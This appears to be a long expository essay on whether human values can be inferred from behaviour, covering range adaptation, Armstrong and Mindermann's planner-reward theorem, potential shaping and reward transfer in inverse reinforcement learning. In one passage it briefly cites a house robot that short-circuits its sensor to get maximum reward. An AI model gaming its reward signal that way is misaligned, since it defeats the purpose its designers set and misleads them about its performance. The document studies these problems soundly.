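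Range adaptation gives both middle symbols the same score, (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5. But when people chose between them, they took the one from the first set 76% of the time. They also estimated its value at about 56 points, compared with 39 for the other. A second group of 55 people gave the same result. Range adaptation would also predict this preference if people treated each pair as a separate context, so Molinaro and Collins ran a version in which the third symbol and its outcome stayed visible even when people couldn't choose it. The preference remained.

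A newer explanation involves no change in value. Wagner, Wolf and Kiebel (2025), in *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making*, suggest that people become more likely to choose an option simply because they have chosen it before. In their model, people learn the actual payoffs and separately build up a bias b towards each option. Choosing an option increases its bias by η(1 − b), and choosing the option it is paired with reduces that bias by ηb, where η is a learning rate. People choose an option more consistently when the other one in the pair is clearly worse, so it ends the learning phase with a larger bias.

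Wagner and colleagues tested this by changing how often people saw each pair of symbols. In their ordinary version, two symbols each gave a prize 70% of the time. One was paired with a symbol that gave a prize 50% of the time, and the other with a symbol that gave one 20% of the time. As in the work of Klein and colleagues, most people (73%) preferred the symbol with the poorer partner. In another version, the partners gave a prize 50% and 40% of the time, and people saw the first pair 50 times and the second 30 times. Only 29% preferred the symbol with the poorer partner in that version. Every symbol gave the same prize, so range adaptation predicts no preference in either version.

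The repetition model fitted best in 11 of 13 comparisons across new and older data. But in the choices where the bias appeared, Klein and colleagues had found no effect of how often people chose each symbol. Hoxha (2025), in *Introducing CORTEX Database*, compared several models across 31 experiments. Range adaptation fitted best overall, though the best model varied between people and tasks. More than one process is probably involved.

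The explanations have different implications for a system that chooses on someone's behalf. If range adaptation is right, the participant has misjudged the symbols' payoffs, and a system that knows them can safely correct her. It can also safely correct a habit, which belongs in the planner. But if the goal explanation is right, the satisfaction of picking the best option is part of her reward function, so a system that only maximised her points would leave out something she cares about.

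### Utility curves that change with the questions

Economists face a similar problem when they estimate a *utility function*, a curve that shows how much someone values different amounts of money. The curve usually flattens as the amounts grow, because a second $100 adds a little less value than the first. They infer it from the person's choices between gambles. If the curve describes the person, it shouldn't depend on which gambles the economist offered.

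Stewart, Reimers and Harris (*On the Origin of Utility, Weighting, and Discounting Functions*, 2015) ran four experiments in which they varied the spread of amounts, probabilities or delays in the questions. The estimated utility, weighting and discounting curves changed shape as a result. They concluded that the shape of these curves depends on the choice environment as well as the individual.

Their explanation is *decision by sampling*. People judge an amount by comparing it with other amounts they have in mind and counting how often it is larger. Ten dollars is larger than three of the four amounts $2, $5, $8 and $15, so its value is 3/4. Among $2, $15, $19 and $25 it is larger than only one, so its value is 1/4. Unlike range adaptation, which uses only the two extremes, decision by sampling uses every amount in the sample.

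Stewart and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people chose between a 40% chance of 75 points and a 30% chance of 100. Some had just seen amounts spread from 25 to 150 points and probabilities packed between 30% and 40%. For them, 75 and 100 ranked next to each other among the amounts, while 30% and 40% were the lowest and highest probabilities, and they preferred the 40% chance. Others had seen amounts packed between 75 and 100 points and probabilities spread from 10% to 60%, and they preferred the 30% chance. Both gambles are worth 30 points on average, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would be as easily swayed if one option were much better.

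*Reexamining How Utility and Weighting Functions Get Their Shapes*, a later study by Alempaki, Canic and colleagues, including Stewart, casts doubt on the shifting curves. They found the shift again in several experiments, but they also found it in designs where decision by sampling predicts no shift. When they compared choices directly, without fitting curves, they found no such pattern. Their simulations showed that fitting a slightly wrong model of choice could produce the shift by itself.

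For example, suppose someone's true utility for x dollars is √x, but an analyst assumes it is linear. Between $0 and $25 her utility rises from 0 to 5, a slope of 0.2 per dollar. Between $25 and $100 it rises from 5 to 10, a slope of about 0.07. If the analyst asked one set of questions about each range, he would think she cared three times as much about a dollar in the first set as in the second, although her values are the same in both.

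So the changing curves are weaker evidence than they first seemed that valuations themselves change. The reversals in the learning experiments don't have this weakness, because they appear directly in the choices. But the findings of Alempaki and colleagues still pose a practical problem for using an estimated curve elsewhere, since a curve fitted to one set of amounts may be wrong for another even if the person hasn't changed.

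### Choices from description and from experience

Anllo and colleagues' participants chose differently depending on whether they had learned about a gamble by playing it or reading about it. Psychologists call this the *description–experience gap* and have studied it mostly with rare events, which people give too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learn from experience. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports that the gap also exists for equally likely outcomes, as with a coin toss.

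*Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* gives the example of vaccination. Parents read about a rare side effect and may overestimate it, while doctors rely on the vaccinations they have given and may underestimate it. The doctors' underestimate can come partly from small samples. If one dose in a thousand causes a reaction, a doctor who has given 50 doses has a 95% chance of never having seen one.

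The parent and the doctor may care equally about the child's health, but an observer who assumed that both were using the true odds would infer that the parent minds side effects more. If a system learned someone's values from choices she based on experience, and she then moved to an environment with printed warnings, the system could mistake her new caution for a change in her values.

### What points and small sums can show

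In the learning experiments, the researchers set the payoffs, which is rare outside the laboratory. The options are abstract symbols with no taste or history, so a participant has little reason to want one except for its payoff. When she chooses a symbol that gives 0.75 points on average over one that gives 2.5, it is reasonable to call this a mistake. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can choose well within every familiar set of options and still choose badly between options from different sets.

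It is much less clear that this applies to the things people care about most. Participants learned about unfamiliar symbols over a few hundred choices at most, for points or small sums of money. People form their views about careers, health or friendship over years, and can talk them over with others. There is also no list of correct payoffs for such things, and some theorists doubt that people have fixed preferences at all. The diner who orders the medium wine may really enjoy it more because she is used to it. A range-adapted score could then accurately measure her enjoyment, at least until she gets used to better wine.

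Even in the laboratory, the effect of context depends on what people expect and attend to. Molinaro and Collins describe an experiment by Hayes and Wedell in which some participants occasionally rated how they felt about the options, while others estimated how much the options would pay. The later choices of those who estimated payoffs depended less on the original context. Juechems and colleagues found that context also mattered less after people had faced choices that mixed options from different contexts. Someone who has always had to compare options across menus may therefore have learned values that apply better to a new one.

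## Can behaviour alone separate values from heuristics?

Outside the laboratory, most observers have only people's choices to go on. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of behaviour is enough to work out which parts of it come from a person's values and which from her rules of thumb. They also argue that preferring simple explanations, the usual remedy when several theories fit the same data, doesn't solve the problem.

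### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows how the environment works and already knows the person's policy π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never come up. She can predict every action, so she would learn nothing by watching for longer. Her only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

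A planner specifies how a person would act under every possible reward function, not just her own. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p that makes the pair compatible with π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for the chosen R and every other R.

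So we can suppose the diner in the canteen wants anything, such as to eat as much salt as possible. If we pair that reward with a planner that takes the green dish whatever she wants, the pair fits every choice she has made or ever will make. The planner is absurd, but we reject it because of what we already believe about people, not because of anything in her choices.

Assigning probabilities to the pairs doesn't help. Suppose an observer is 99% confident in one compatible pair and 1% confident in another. After a million choices, her confidence in each should be unchanged, because both pairs predicted every choice.

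### Five readings of one diner

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs, which anyone can build from a policy without knowing anything about the person:

- The *indifferent* planner follows π whatever the reward, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The *greedy* planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for doing anything else.
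- The *anti-greedy* planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. The reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for doing anything else.

They also show that if (p, R) is compatible, so is (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats each reward function as if it were its negative. By this definition, (−p)(R) = p(−R), so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

| Pair | What the diner wants | Why she takes the green dish |
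|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Health | She uses colour as a cue for health |
| Indifferent | Nothing | She always does |
| Greedy | To do exactly what she does | She is perfectly rational |
| Anti-greedy | To do anything else | She always picks what she likes least |
| Reversed | To be unhealthy | She uses colour as a cue, but pursues the opposite of what she wants |

A system that accepted the indifferent pair would have no reason to order one dish over another. If it accepted the reversed pair, it would order the less healthy dish every time. If it accepted the anti-greedy pair, it would avoid green dishes, and in canteen B this would usually happen to get her the healthier meal.

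The greedy pair is harder to dismiss because, in the canteen, it matches the earlier reading that diners value greenness, and some diners may really love green food. An observer therefore can't rule out all the degenerate pairs and keep what is left.

Knowing how an agent works inside may not settle the matter either. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a post that set out an early version of the argument, describes a machine that presses button 0 until somebody else presses a button marked X. It then presses button 1 until somebody presses X again, and so on. Even though we know the machine's entire program, three different accounts of its values fit. It may want to press button 0, with X working like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, with X freeing it from an annoying social obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys pressing.

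### How much a system could lose

If a system can't tell which reward function is right, it might look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well under all of them. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that there are limits to how well this can work. They studied agents whose reward signal might be wrong in any way. One example is a house robot that gets the maximum reading by standing in the shower and short-circuiting its sensor. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating an irrational person's policy as a corrupted signal of what that person wants.

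Suppose the system acts for t steps and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. For any reward function R, the function 1 − R fits the same evidence, so the system behaves the same way whichever of the two is true. If its total reward is G under R, its total is t − G under 1 − R.

Let M be the most that any policy could earn by R, and m the least. The system's regret is then

- M − G if R is the true reward
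- (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m if the mirror image is

The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst possible policy. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest therefore shows that, whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest possible regret.

For each of 100 lunches, let R be 1 for the healthier dish and 0 for the other. A system that orders the healthier dish k times has a regret of 100 − k if the diner wants health, and k if she wants the opposite. The worst-case regret is lowest at k = 50, where it is 50 either way, and the system could choose k = 50 without having watched her at all.

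This is a worst case, and Everitt and colleagues themselves call it unsurprising, since they put no limit on how the signal could be wrong. If a designer thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the diner wants to be unhealthy, always ordering the healthier dish loses an expected 0.0001 points over the 100 lunches, which is negligible. But the designer can't have got that probability from the diner's choices, which fit both rewards equally well.

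### Watching the person in more environments

An obvious way to try to separate values from heuristics is to see how someone behaves in other situations. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet, which is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he has the cards.

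Most people would want to watch another hand in which Alice knows Bob's cards. If she calls when she knows she will win, they will conclude that she wants the money, assuming that people act on what they want when they know the facts. An observer who thought Alice always does the opposite of what she wants would conclude from the same call that she wanted to lose.

Observing behaviour in more environments removes the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described in optimal behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) showed that an experimenter who can set the transition dynamics and watch an optimal agent in each new environment needs only a small number of experiments to recover any reward function that isn't constant. Only the function's scale and zero point remain unknown. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead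 to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

The result depends on the agent being optimal everywhere. Without that assumption, a planner can include a separate rule for each environment, and the indifferent planner does whatever the person does in each one.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to exclude such planners by assuming that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This rules out some strange explanations, but not the reversed pair, because someone who maximises a reward in every task behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative in every task. Shah and colleagues therefore also had to assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

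Even assuming one way of planning may be too much. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people may use some heuristics only for certain kinds of task. In the stock-market experiments described earlier, people changed their rules, often slowly, when the payoffs changed, which supports this concern.

### Narrower sets of planners

No practical method allows for every conceivable planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out that methods learning from behaviour alone have to make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour. A few reasonable restrictions might seem enough to remove the ambiguity.

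Behaviour alone can sometimes separate values from heuristics. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) assumes a specific rule for how deliberate and automatic thinking combine to produce a choice. Under this rule, an analyst who sees only a person's choices from menus of two and three options can work out which of the 720 possible rankings of six options is the person's deliberate ranking. The analyst can then predict the person's choices from larger menus.

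Other economic models of imperfect choice are less helpful. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that three of them leave the preference ambiguous even if the analyst has seen a choice from every possible menu, because when one version of such a model fits the data, another generally does too.

The same difficulty arises when AI developers ask people which of two responses is better and train a model on the answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes each comparison by

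log odds = default + attention × difference in value

The log odds are the logarithm of how often people choose the first response divided by how often they choose the second. The default covers habits such as favouring a familiar format. The difference in value is what people would find if they considered all the relevant information, and attention is how strongly that difference affects their choice.

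Suppose people choose the first response about 73% of the time, so the log odds are about 1. Different values could produce these same votes. The first response may be better by 1, with attention at 1 and no default. Or it may be *worse* by 2, with attention at 0.5 and a default of 2 in its favour because it looks more confident, which also gives log odds of 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1.

Xing proves that any reward can fit the votes, given some combination of attention and defaults. If we rule out defaults, the reward must at least rank each pair as the majority did, but attention can still make a large difference in value look small. An even vote may therefore mean that two responses are equally good or that one has a serious flaw few people noticed, and we can't tell which by collecting more votes of the same kind.

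Developers can sometimes tell from votes that something is wrong. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, Xing found a cyclic pattern too strong to be chance, which no single reward can represent. Uneven attention would produce such a pattern, but a developer can't learn from the pattern alone how to correct the reward.

### Does a preference for simplicity help?

Scientists also face many explanations that fit their data equally well. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists usually choose a simple one. This preference, known as *Occam's razor*, seems to work well. The indifferent planner looks like the sort of contrived explanation it should exclude.

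To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A list of 100 green dishes is simple because a short program can print "green" 100 times. A haphazard list of 100 dishes has no program much shorter than the list.

Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Take the simplest compatible pair (p, R), and call the length of its program K.
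2. Add an instruction to apply p to R. The result is a program for the policy π.
3. Add another short instruction that turns π into a degenerate pair, such as "follow π whatever the reward" or "give a reward of 1 for following π".

If the added instructions have length c, each degenerate pair has a complexity of at most K + c. No compatible pair has a complexity below K, so the degenerate pairs are all among the simplest. For example, if the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and the instructions take 100, a degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original.

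Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Requiring a simple reward function favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, while requiring a simple planner favours the greedy one. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent pair, since it runs about as fast as the policy. Even if the planner and the reward function had to be about equally complex, an observer could treat the diner as indifferent at breakfast and greedy at lunch, which would divide the complexity between the planner and the reward function.

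A more technical objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) acknowledges that some subjectivity remains in this choice. For any two languages, an object's complexities differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be as large as we like if we choose the languages freely. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their conclusion fails in some languages, such as one that writes the reasonable pair as "0" and gives every other pair an extremely long name. They therefore restrict it to languages in which the added instructions are short, as they are in ordinary ones. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language. But someone would already have to know which pair is right to design a language that favours it, so this objection doesn't show how to learn values from behaviour.

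### What remains a conjecture

The proof leaves open the possibility that the reasonable pair is the simplest compatible one, with the degenerate pairs slightly more complex. Even a slight difference could be enough to favour the reasonable pair. The usual way of converting simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of complexity, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely.

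Armstrong and Mindermann think that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the simplest ones, but they present this as a conjecture. They can't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable", and they suspect that a definition would already solve most of the problem. They offer three arguments:

- A reasonable pair has to describe people's biases in great detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner has to get such differences right.
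- People disagree about what is rational, so any particular pair also contains information about whoever made the judgement. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* puts this more briefly: biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values for a very long time without finding one.

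The first argument is weaker than it looks. Any program that reproduces what people pay for chocolate and wine has to include the effect of those digits, even if it mentions no values, so this detail adds complexity to the policy as well as to the reasonable pair. The argument works only if the pair needs a longer program than the policy, and the shortest program for the policy might specify the pair and derive the policy from it. If people's brains calculate what they want and then distort the result in regular ways, imitating that process may be the shortest way to predict them.

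The second argument has a similar gap. A short program can determine many things that its output doesn't, so the extra information in a pair needn't make its program much longer. The long search for a simple method is some evidence for the conjecture, but physicists also searched for a long time before finding simple laws.

The comparison with physics suggests that the argument may prove too much. We could build a degenerate theory of the universe with a single law, "this exact history happens". If the history is as simple as the shortest theory that generates it, this theory is nearly as simple as the true one, yet few people would conclude that we can't discover laws of nature. However, a physicist who only wants to predict what happens next can use any theory that predicts correctly, whereas a system that acts for the diner needs the right reward function. We also have less reason to think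 that people have a single reward function than that nature follows laws.

The conjecture is plausible, but the arguments for it are not strong. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair is a problem. Suppose the reasonable pair is the simplest and the two minus signs add five bits to the description of the reversed pair. The reversed pair is then 32 times less likely, which leaves about a 3% chance that the diner wants to be unhealthy, and observing her further would not lower that chance. In a language where "avoid illness" took longer to write than "seek illness", the odds could even favour the reversed pair.

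### Explaining more instead of describing briefly

Perhaps we should judge an account of someone's biases by whether it applies to many tasks, rather than by the length of its program. Suppose the diner also picks cereal by the colour of the box and medicines by the colour of the label. A planner that uses colour as a cue explains all these choices with a few ordinary wants, such as eating well and getting over a cold. The greedy pair needs a new reward for each task, and we can't write that reward down until we have seen what she does in that task.

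This seems a better test than length alone, and it counts heavily against the indifferent and greedy pairs. But the reversed pair passes as easily as the reasonable one, since staying ill is as simple a goal as getting well. To exclude the reversed pair, we would have to assume that people are closer to rational than to the exact opposite, at least in easy tasks.

The test also assumes that a system should act on the account that explains the most. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* questions this. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes how we treat people as having beliefs and desires in order to predict them. A system meant to satisfy someone's preferences has a different purpose, and the simplest account for predicting a person, such as the daily smoker who wishes to quit, need not be the best one for satisfying their preferences.

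### How do people manage it?

People regularly judge what others want and what mistakes they make, and these judgements often agree. For example, hardly anyone thinks that the digits of a social security number affect how much a person *values* chocolate. If behaviour alone isn't enough to separate values from mistakes, it may seem puzzling that people do it so easily.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the theorem applies to people too. People can't get these judgements from behaviour alone, so they must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. Someone who guesses that the diner wants health probably assumes that few people care much about the colour of their lunch.

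We make such judgements without effort, so they feel simple, but most social skills feel simple too, and programmers have found those very hard to write down. Asking the diner what she wants also requires assumptions, because her answer is part of her behaviour, and the indifferent planner reproduces her words as well as her choices. We have to assume that she knows what she wants and is telling the truth. Both assumptions may well be reasonable, and a later section considers which assumptions a system could use.

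This answer explains why people agree, but their agreement doesn't prove them right, since a whole community could share a mistaken belief about what its members want. People also agree less than the chocolate example suggests. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between lotteries. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A system that learned the rules of rationality from these people would have learned different rules depending on which participants it learned from and whether they had heard the argument yet.

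## If the heuristic were known, would the inferred values carry over?

An observer who knew exactly how a person turns her values into choices could rule out many of the absurd readings in the previous section, including the one where the diner wants to be unhealthy. But even with a single known planner, several reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, and they may imply different preferences in a new environment.

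### Two readings of a commuter

A commuter chooses between two trains each evening. Train a has a coffee bar and goes to station L. Train b has none and goes to station R. From either station she walks home, which ends the episode. She takes train a about 73% of the time.

The observer knows her planner. She looks ahead to the walk, she is Boltzmann-rational, and she counts a reward that comes one step later at 0.9 of its value. Two readings fit:

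- On the coffee reading, coffee is worth 1 to her and nothing else matters. Train a is worth 1 in total and train b is worth 0.
- On the station reading, riding train a is worth 1 and riding train b is worth 9, but she loathes the walk home from station R, which is worth −10. The walk comes a step later, so it counts as −9, and train b is again worth 9 − 9 = 0.

The totals are the same, so both readings predict that she takes train a 73% of the time, and watching her for more evenings won't show which reading is correct. The railway then swaps the destinations.

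| Total value | Coffee reading: train a | Coffee reading: train b | Station reading: train a | Station reading: train b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the swap | 1 | 0 | −8 | 9 |

If she only wants coffee, a system that assumes she values station R will now put her on the wrong train every evening. This happens even though the commuter uses no rule of thumb and the observer correctly understands how she decides. Train b and station R always came together, so her choices showed only their combined value.

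### Potential shaping

The station reading comes from a general recipe called *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Take any reward function r, and any function h that assigns a number to each state. Rawat and Rust write the new reward as

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) p(s′|s, a) − h(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, and p(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum is over all possible next states. The *discount factor* β is the 0.9 in the example and is unrelated to the β of Boltzmann rationality.

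In the station reading, h is 10 at station R and 0 everywhere else. Boarding train b therefore gains 0.9 × 10 = 9, and walking home from R loses 10.

The value of h at a state is added to a person's total when she enters the state and subtracted when she leaves it. Suppose she passes through states s₀, s₁ and s₂. The first step adds βh(s₁) − h(s₀) to her total. The second adds βh(s₂) − h(s₁), which is discounted to β²h(s₂) − βh(s₁) because it comes one step later. The two βh(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step. Only −h(s₀) remains, and it can't affect which plan she prefers because it is the same for every plan that starts from s₀. If the outcomes are uncertain, the terms cancel on average.

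The advance and the repayment cancel only if the p in the formula matches how the world works. After the swap, she still gets the advance of 9 for boarding train b, as if it went to R, but it now goes to L, where she repays nothing. She gets no advance for boarding train a, which now takes her to R, where she must repay 10.

For a person like the commuter, potential shaping accounts for all of the remaining ambiguity. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that once the scale of the rewards is fixed, all reward functions that produce the same choice probabilities differ only by potential shaping. Since h can take any value in each state, this leaves one free number per state. A problem with 20 states and five actions has 100 rewards to infer, and behaviour does not determine 20 of the 100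 degrees of freedom.

One reward that always fits is the logarithm of the person's choice probabilities. For the commuter, this reward is about −0.31 for train a, about −1.31 for train b, and zero for the stations. It is a version of the greedy reading from the previous section, in which a person values doing exactly what she does, and even full knowledge of her planner doesn't rule it out.

Even when we know the heuristic, choices can reveal still less about a person's values. Suppose we know that a flat-hunter takes the cheapest flat and considers the commute only if two rents are equal. We can't infer from her choices how much extra rent she would pay to save ten minutes of travel, because she would choose the same way whether that amount was $5 or $500. A system would need that figure to find her a flat in a city with very long commutes.

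### Why a small change can be enough

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this problem affects all the standard models of behaviour, which treat agents as optimal, as Boltzmann-rational, or as maximising reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. If the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones in even one state, a reward inferred with any of these models is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The same is true of any other model in which rewards affect behaviour only through the expected values of actions.

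They also measured how wrong the inferred reward could be, using a distance that compares how two reward functions rank policies. The distance runs from 0 to 1, and it is 1 between a reward function and its opposite. However small the change in dynamics, the distance between two rewards that fit the old behaviour can reach 1.

Surprisingly, a reward learned in one environment can fail in a nearly identical one, because very large rewards that cancel out in the first may not cancel out in the second. Suppose train a arrives at platform 1 half the time and platform 2 the other half, and the commuter gains 1,000 points from platform 1 and loses 1,000 from platform 2. These rewards average to zero, so they don't affect her choices. If the train starts using platform 1 on 51% of evenings, they add 20 points to train a, far more than the coffee does. But her past choices also fit the opposite rewards,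 under which the same change would subtract 20 points.

Changing the discount factor causes the same problem, as Skalse and Abate also proved. A designer might want a system to be more or less patient than the person it learned from. If the system uses a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, train b is worth 9 − 5 = 4 under the station reading, which is more than train a, even though the trains' routes haven't changed. Any discount factor below 0.8 has this effect in this example.

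Skalse and Abate describe their analysis as essentially a worst case, and a real commuter is unlikely to care that much about platforms. Limiting the size of the rewards helps a good deal. If a platform can be worth at most 10 points either way, the change from 50% to 51% makes a difference of at most 0.2 points.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the possible rewards are limited in size, a reward learned in one environment loses little value in environments with sufficiently similar dynamics. So despite the worst case, not every small change is dangerous. But the designer has to supply the limit, because the commuter's choices fit the enormous rewards equally well.

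### Watching the same person in a second environment

An observer who could watch the commuter after the swap would soon reject the station reading, which predicts that she would take train a about once in 24 million evenings. The coffee reading still predicts that she would take it on 73% of evenings.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that two environments can be enough to find the reward function, apart from a constant added to every reward, if the person has the same rewards in both and the dynamics differ enough. In 2022, Rolland and colleagues gave an exact test for whether the dynamics differ enough.

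The test treats all the rewards as one long list of numbers. In each environment, the changes to this list that potential shaping allows form a *subspace*, meaning that adding two allowed changes or rescaling one gives another allowed change. A change can stay hidden in both environments only if it belongs to both subspaces. Adding the same constant to every reward always belongs to both, but it's harmless here because it doesn't affect which policy is best. If the two subspaces share no other changes, the reward function is known up to an added constant.

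In symbols, the condition is

rank [E − βP₀, E − βP₁] = 2|S| − 1

|S| is the number of states. The matrix E copies each state's h to all the actions available there, and P₀ and P₁ average h over the next states in the two environments. Each half of the combined matrix has |S| columns, one for each free number in h. The *rank* counts how many of the 2|S| columns are independent. One is always redundant because of the constant, so the condition requires all the rest to be independent.

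The swapped trains fail this test. On a third reading, the commuter loves riding either train, which is worth an extra 9 points to her, and loathes the walk home from either station, which is worth −10. This reading still works after the swap because each train still ends at one of the stations. Now suppose the railway extends train b to her front door. Under this reading, train b is worth 9 and train a is worth 1 + 9 − 9 = 1, so a system that relied on it would put her on train b and she would miss her coffee.

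Passing the test may not be enough either. The proofs assume that the observer knows the person's exact choice probabilities, but a real observer has to estimate them from a limited number of choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, which we can call a good room and a bad room. The person wants to be in the good room and has two buttons. In the first environment the buttons do nothing. In the second, one of them has a very slight effect when she presses it in the bad room. She therefore presses them almost at random, and a reward for being in the *bad* room explains her behaviour nearly as well as the true reward.

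The rank condition holds in this example no matter how small the button's effect is. But in a third environment, where a button in the good room controls whether she stays there, a system with the wrong reward would keep leaving the room.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the environments are by an angle θ between the two subspaces, leaving out the constant that they always share. If the inferred reward explains behaviour in both environments with an error of at most ε, they prove that its regret in any new environment is at most proportional to

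ε / sin²(θ/2)

The value of sin²(θ/2) falls from 0.5 at an angle of 90 degrees to about 0.0076 at 10 degrees, so the guarantee is about 66 times weaker at 10 degrees. The constant of proportionality also tends to be large, so the guarantee often requires a very accurate fit.

They tested the idea with simulated agents crossing a grid, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. The chance that the wind pushed an agent an extra cell ranged from 1% to 100%. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the inferred rewards then worked better both in a south wind and in a windless grid with shifted controls.

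### Can one environment be enough?

A designer can also reduce the ambiguity by assuming that rewards depend only on a person's state, not on her actions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged ant. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, a method that imitated the original behaviour failed completely, but a method designed to separate the reward from the dynamics let the ant learn a new way to crawl.

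Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a test for when a single environment suffices under this assumption:

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1

P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the person's own policy, and I is the identity matrix. They argue that large environments with randomly chosen dynamics nearly always pass.

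The test seems too weak. Suppose it rains on one evening in five, whatever the commuter does. We can't infer from her choices how much she minds the rain, because she never has a chance to avoid it. But the condition can hold anyway, since it depends only on how she moves between states on average and not on whether her actions make any difference. A system would later have no basis for choosing between a covered route and an open one.

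The assumption itself is also doubtful for people. Rawat and Rust point out that economic applications rarely satisfy it, because people's actions usually affect their payoff directly. For example, the commuter gets her coffee from taking a particular train, not from arriving anywhere.

### Choosing which environments to watch

If the observer can choose the environments, some choices are much more informative than others. Villin and colleagues developed a method for choosing them. It first has the demonstrator act in each available environment in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that should reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain.

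The tests used sets of 100 small mazes, in which a simulated demonstrator had up to three goals of different value. Going through the mazes in turn took 100 demonstrations to reach a given accuracy. A version that chose the mazes from the start reached the same accuracy with 20. The full method, which begins with a round of all-purpose demonstrations, caught up with that version after about 60.

The method often picked unsolvable mazes. If walls block every goal but leave plenty of open space, the demonstrator wanders at random. This shows that it values all ordinary cells equally, which is harder to see when it is heading for a goal.

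The choice of environments mattered most when some of the available ones were nearly alike and a few were unusual. In Villin and colleagues' artificial decision problems, described earlier, where lower scores are better, choosing among ten such environments gave a score of 12.6. Taking them in turn gave 19.6, hardly better than the 20.0 from copying the demonstrator's policy from a single environment. When the ten environments were all about equally different, choosing made little difference, scoring 2.9 compared with 3.2 for taking them in turn.

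If none of the available environments reveals some part of the reward, no method of choosing among them can help. Villin and colleagues show that the resulting error remains however many demonstrations the observer collects. For example, a commuter who has never had a train to her front door can't show what she would give up for one.

Such experiments are practical in a driving simulator, where the road is easy to change and a skilled driver's time is expensive. Outside the laboratory, an observer usually has to wait for someone else to change the environment, as when a railway changes its timetable.

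### Predictions that survive the ambiguity

Economists have the same problem and often don't need to solve it completely. They want to predict what people would do after a particular change, which they call a *counterfactual*. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, showed that some of these predictions are reliable even when the reward function is uncertain. They call a counterfactual *identified* if every model that fits the data predicts the same response, because it then doesn't matter which model is true. They studied firms entering and leaving a market and farmers deciding how to use their land, and found both identified and unidentified counterfactuals in both cases.

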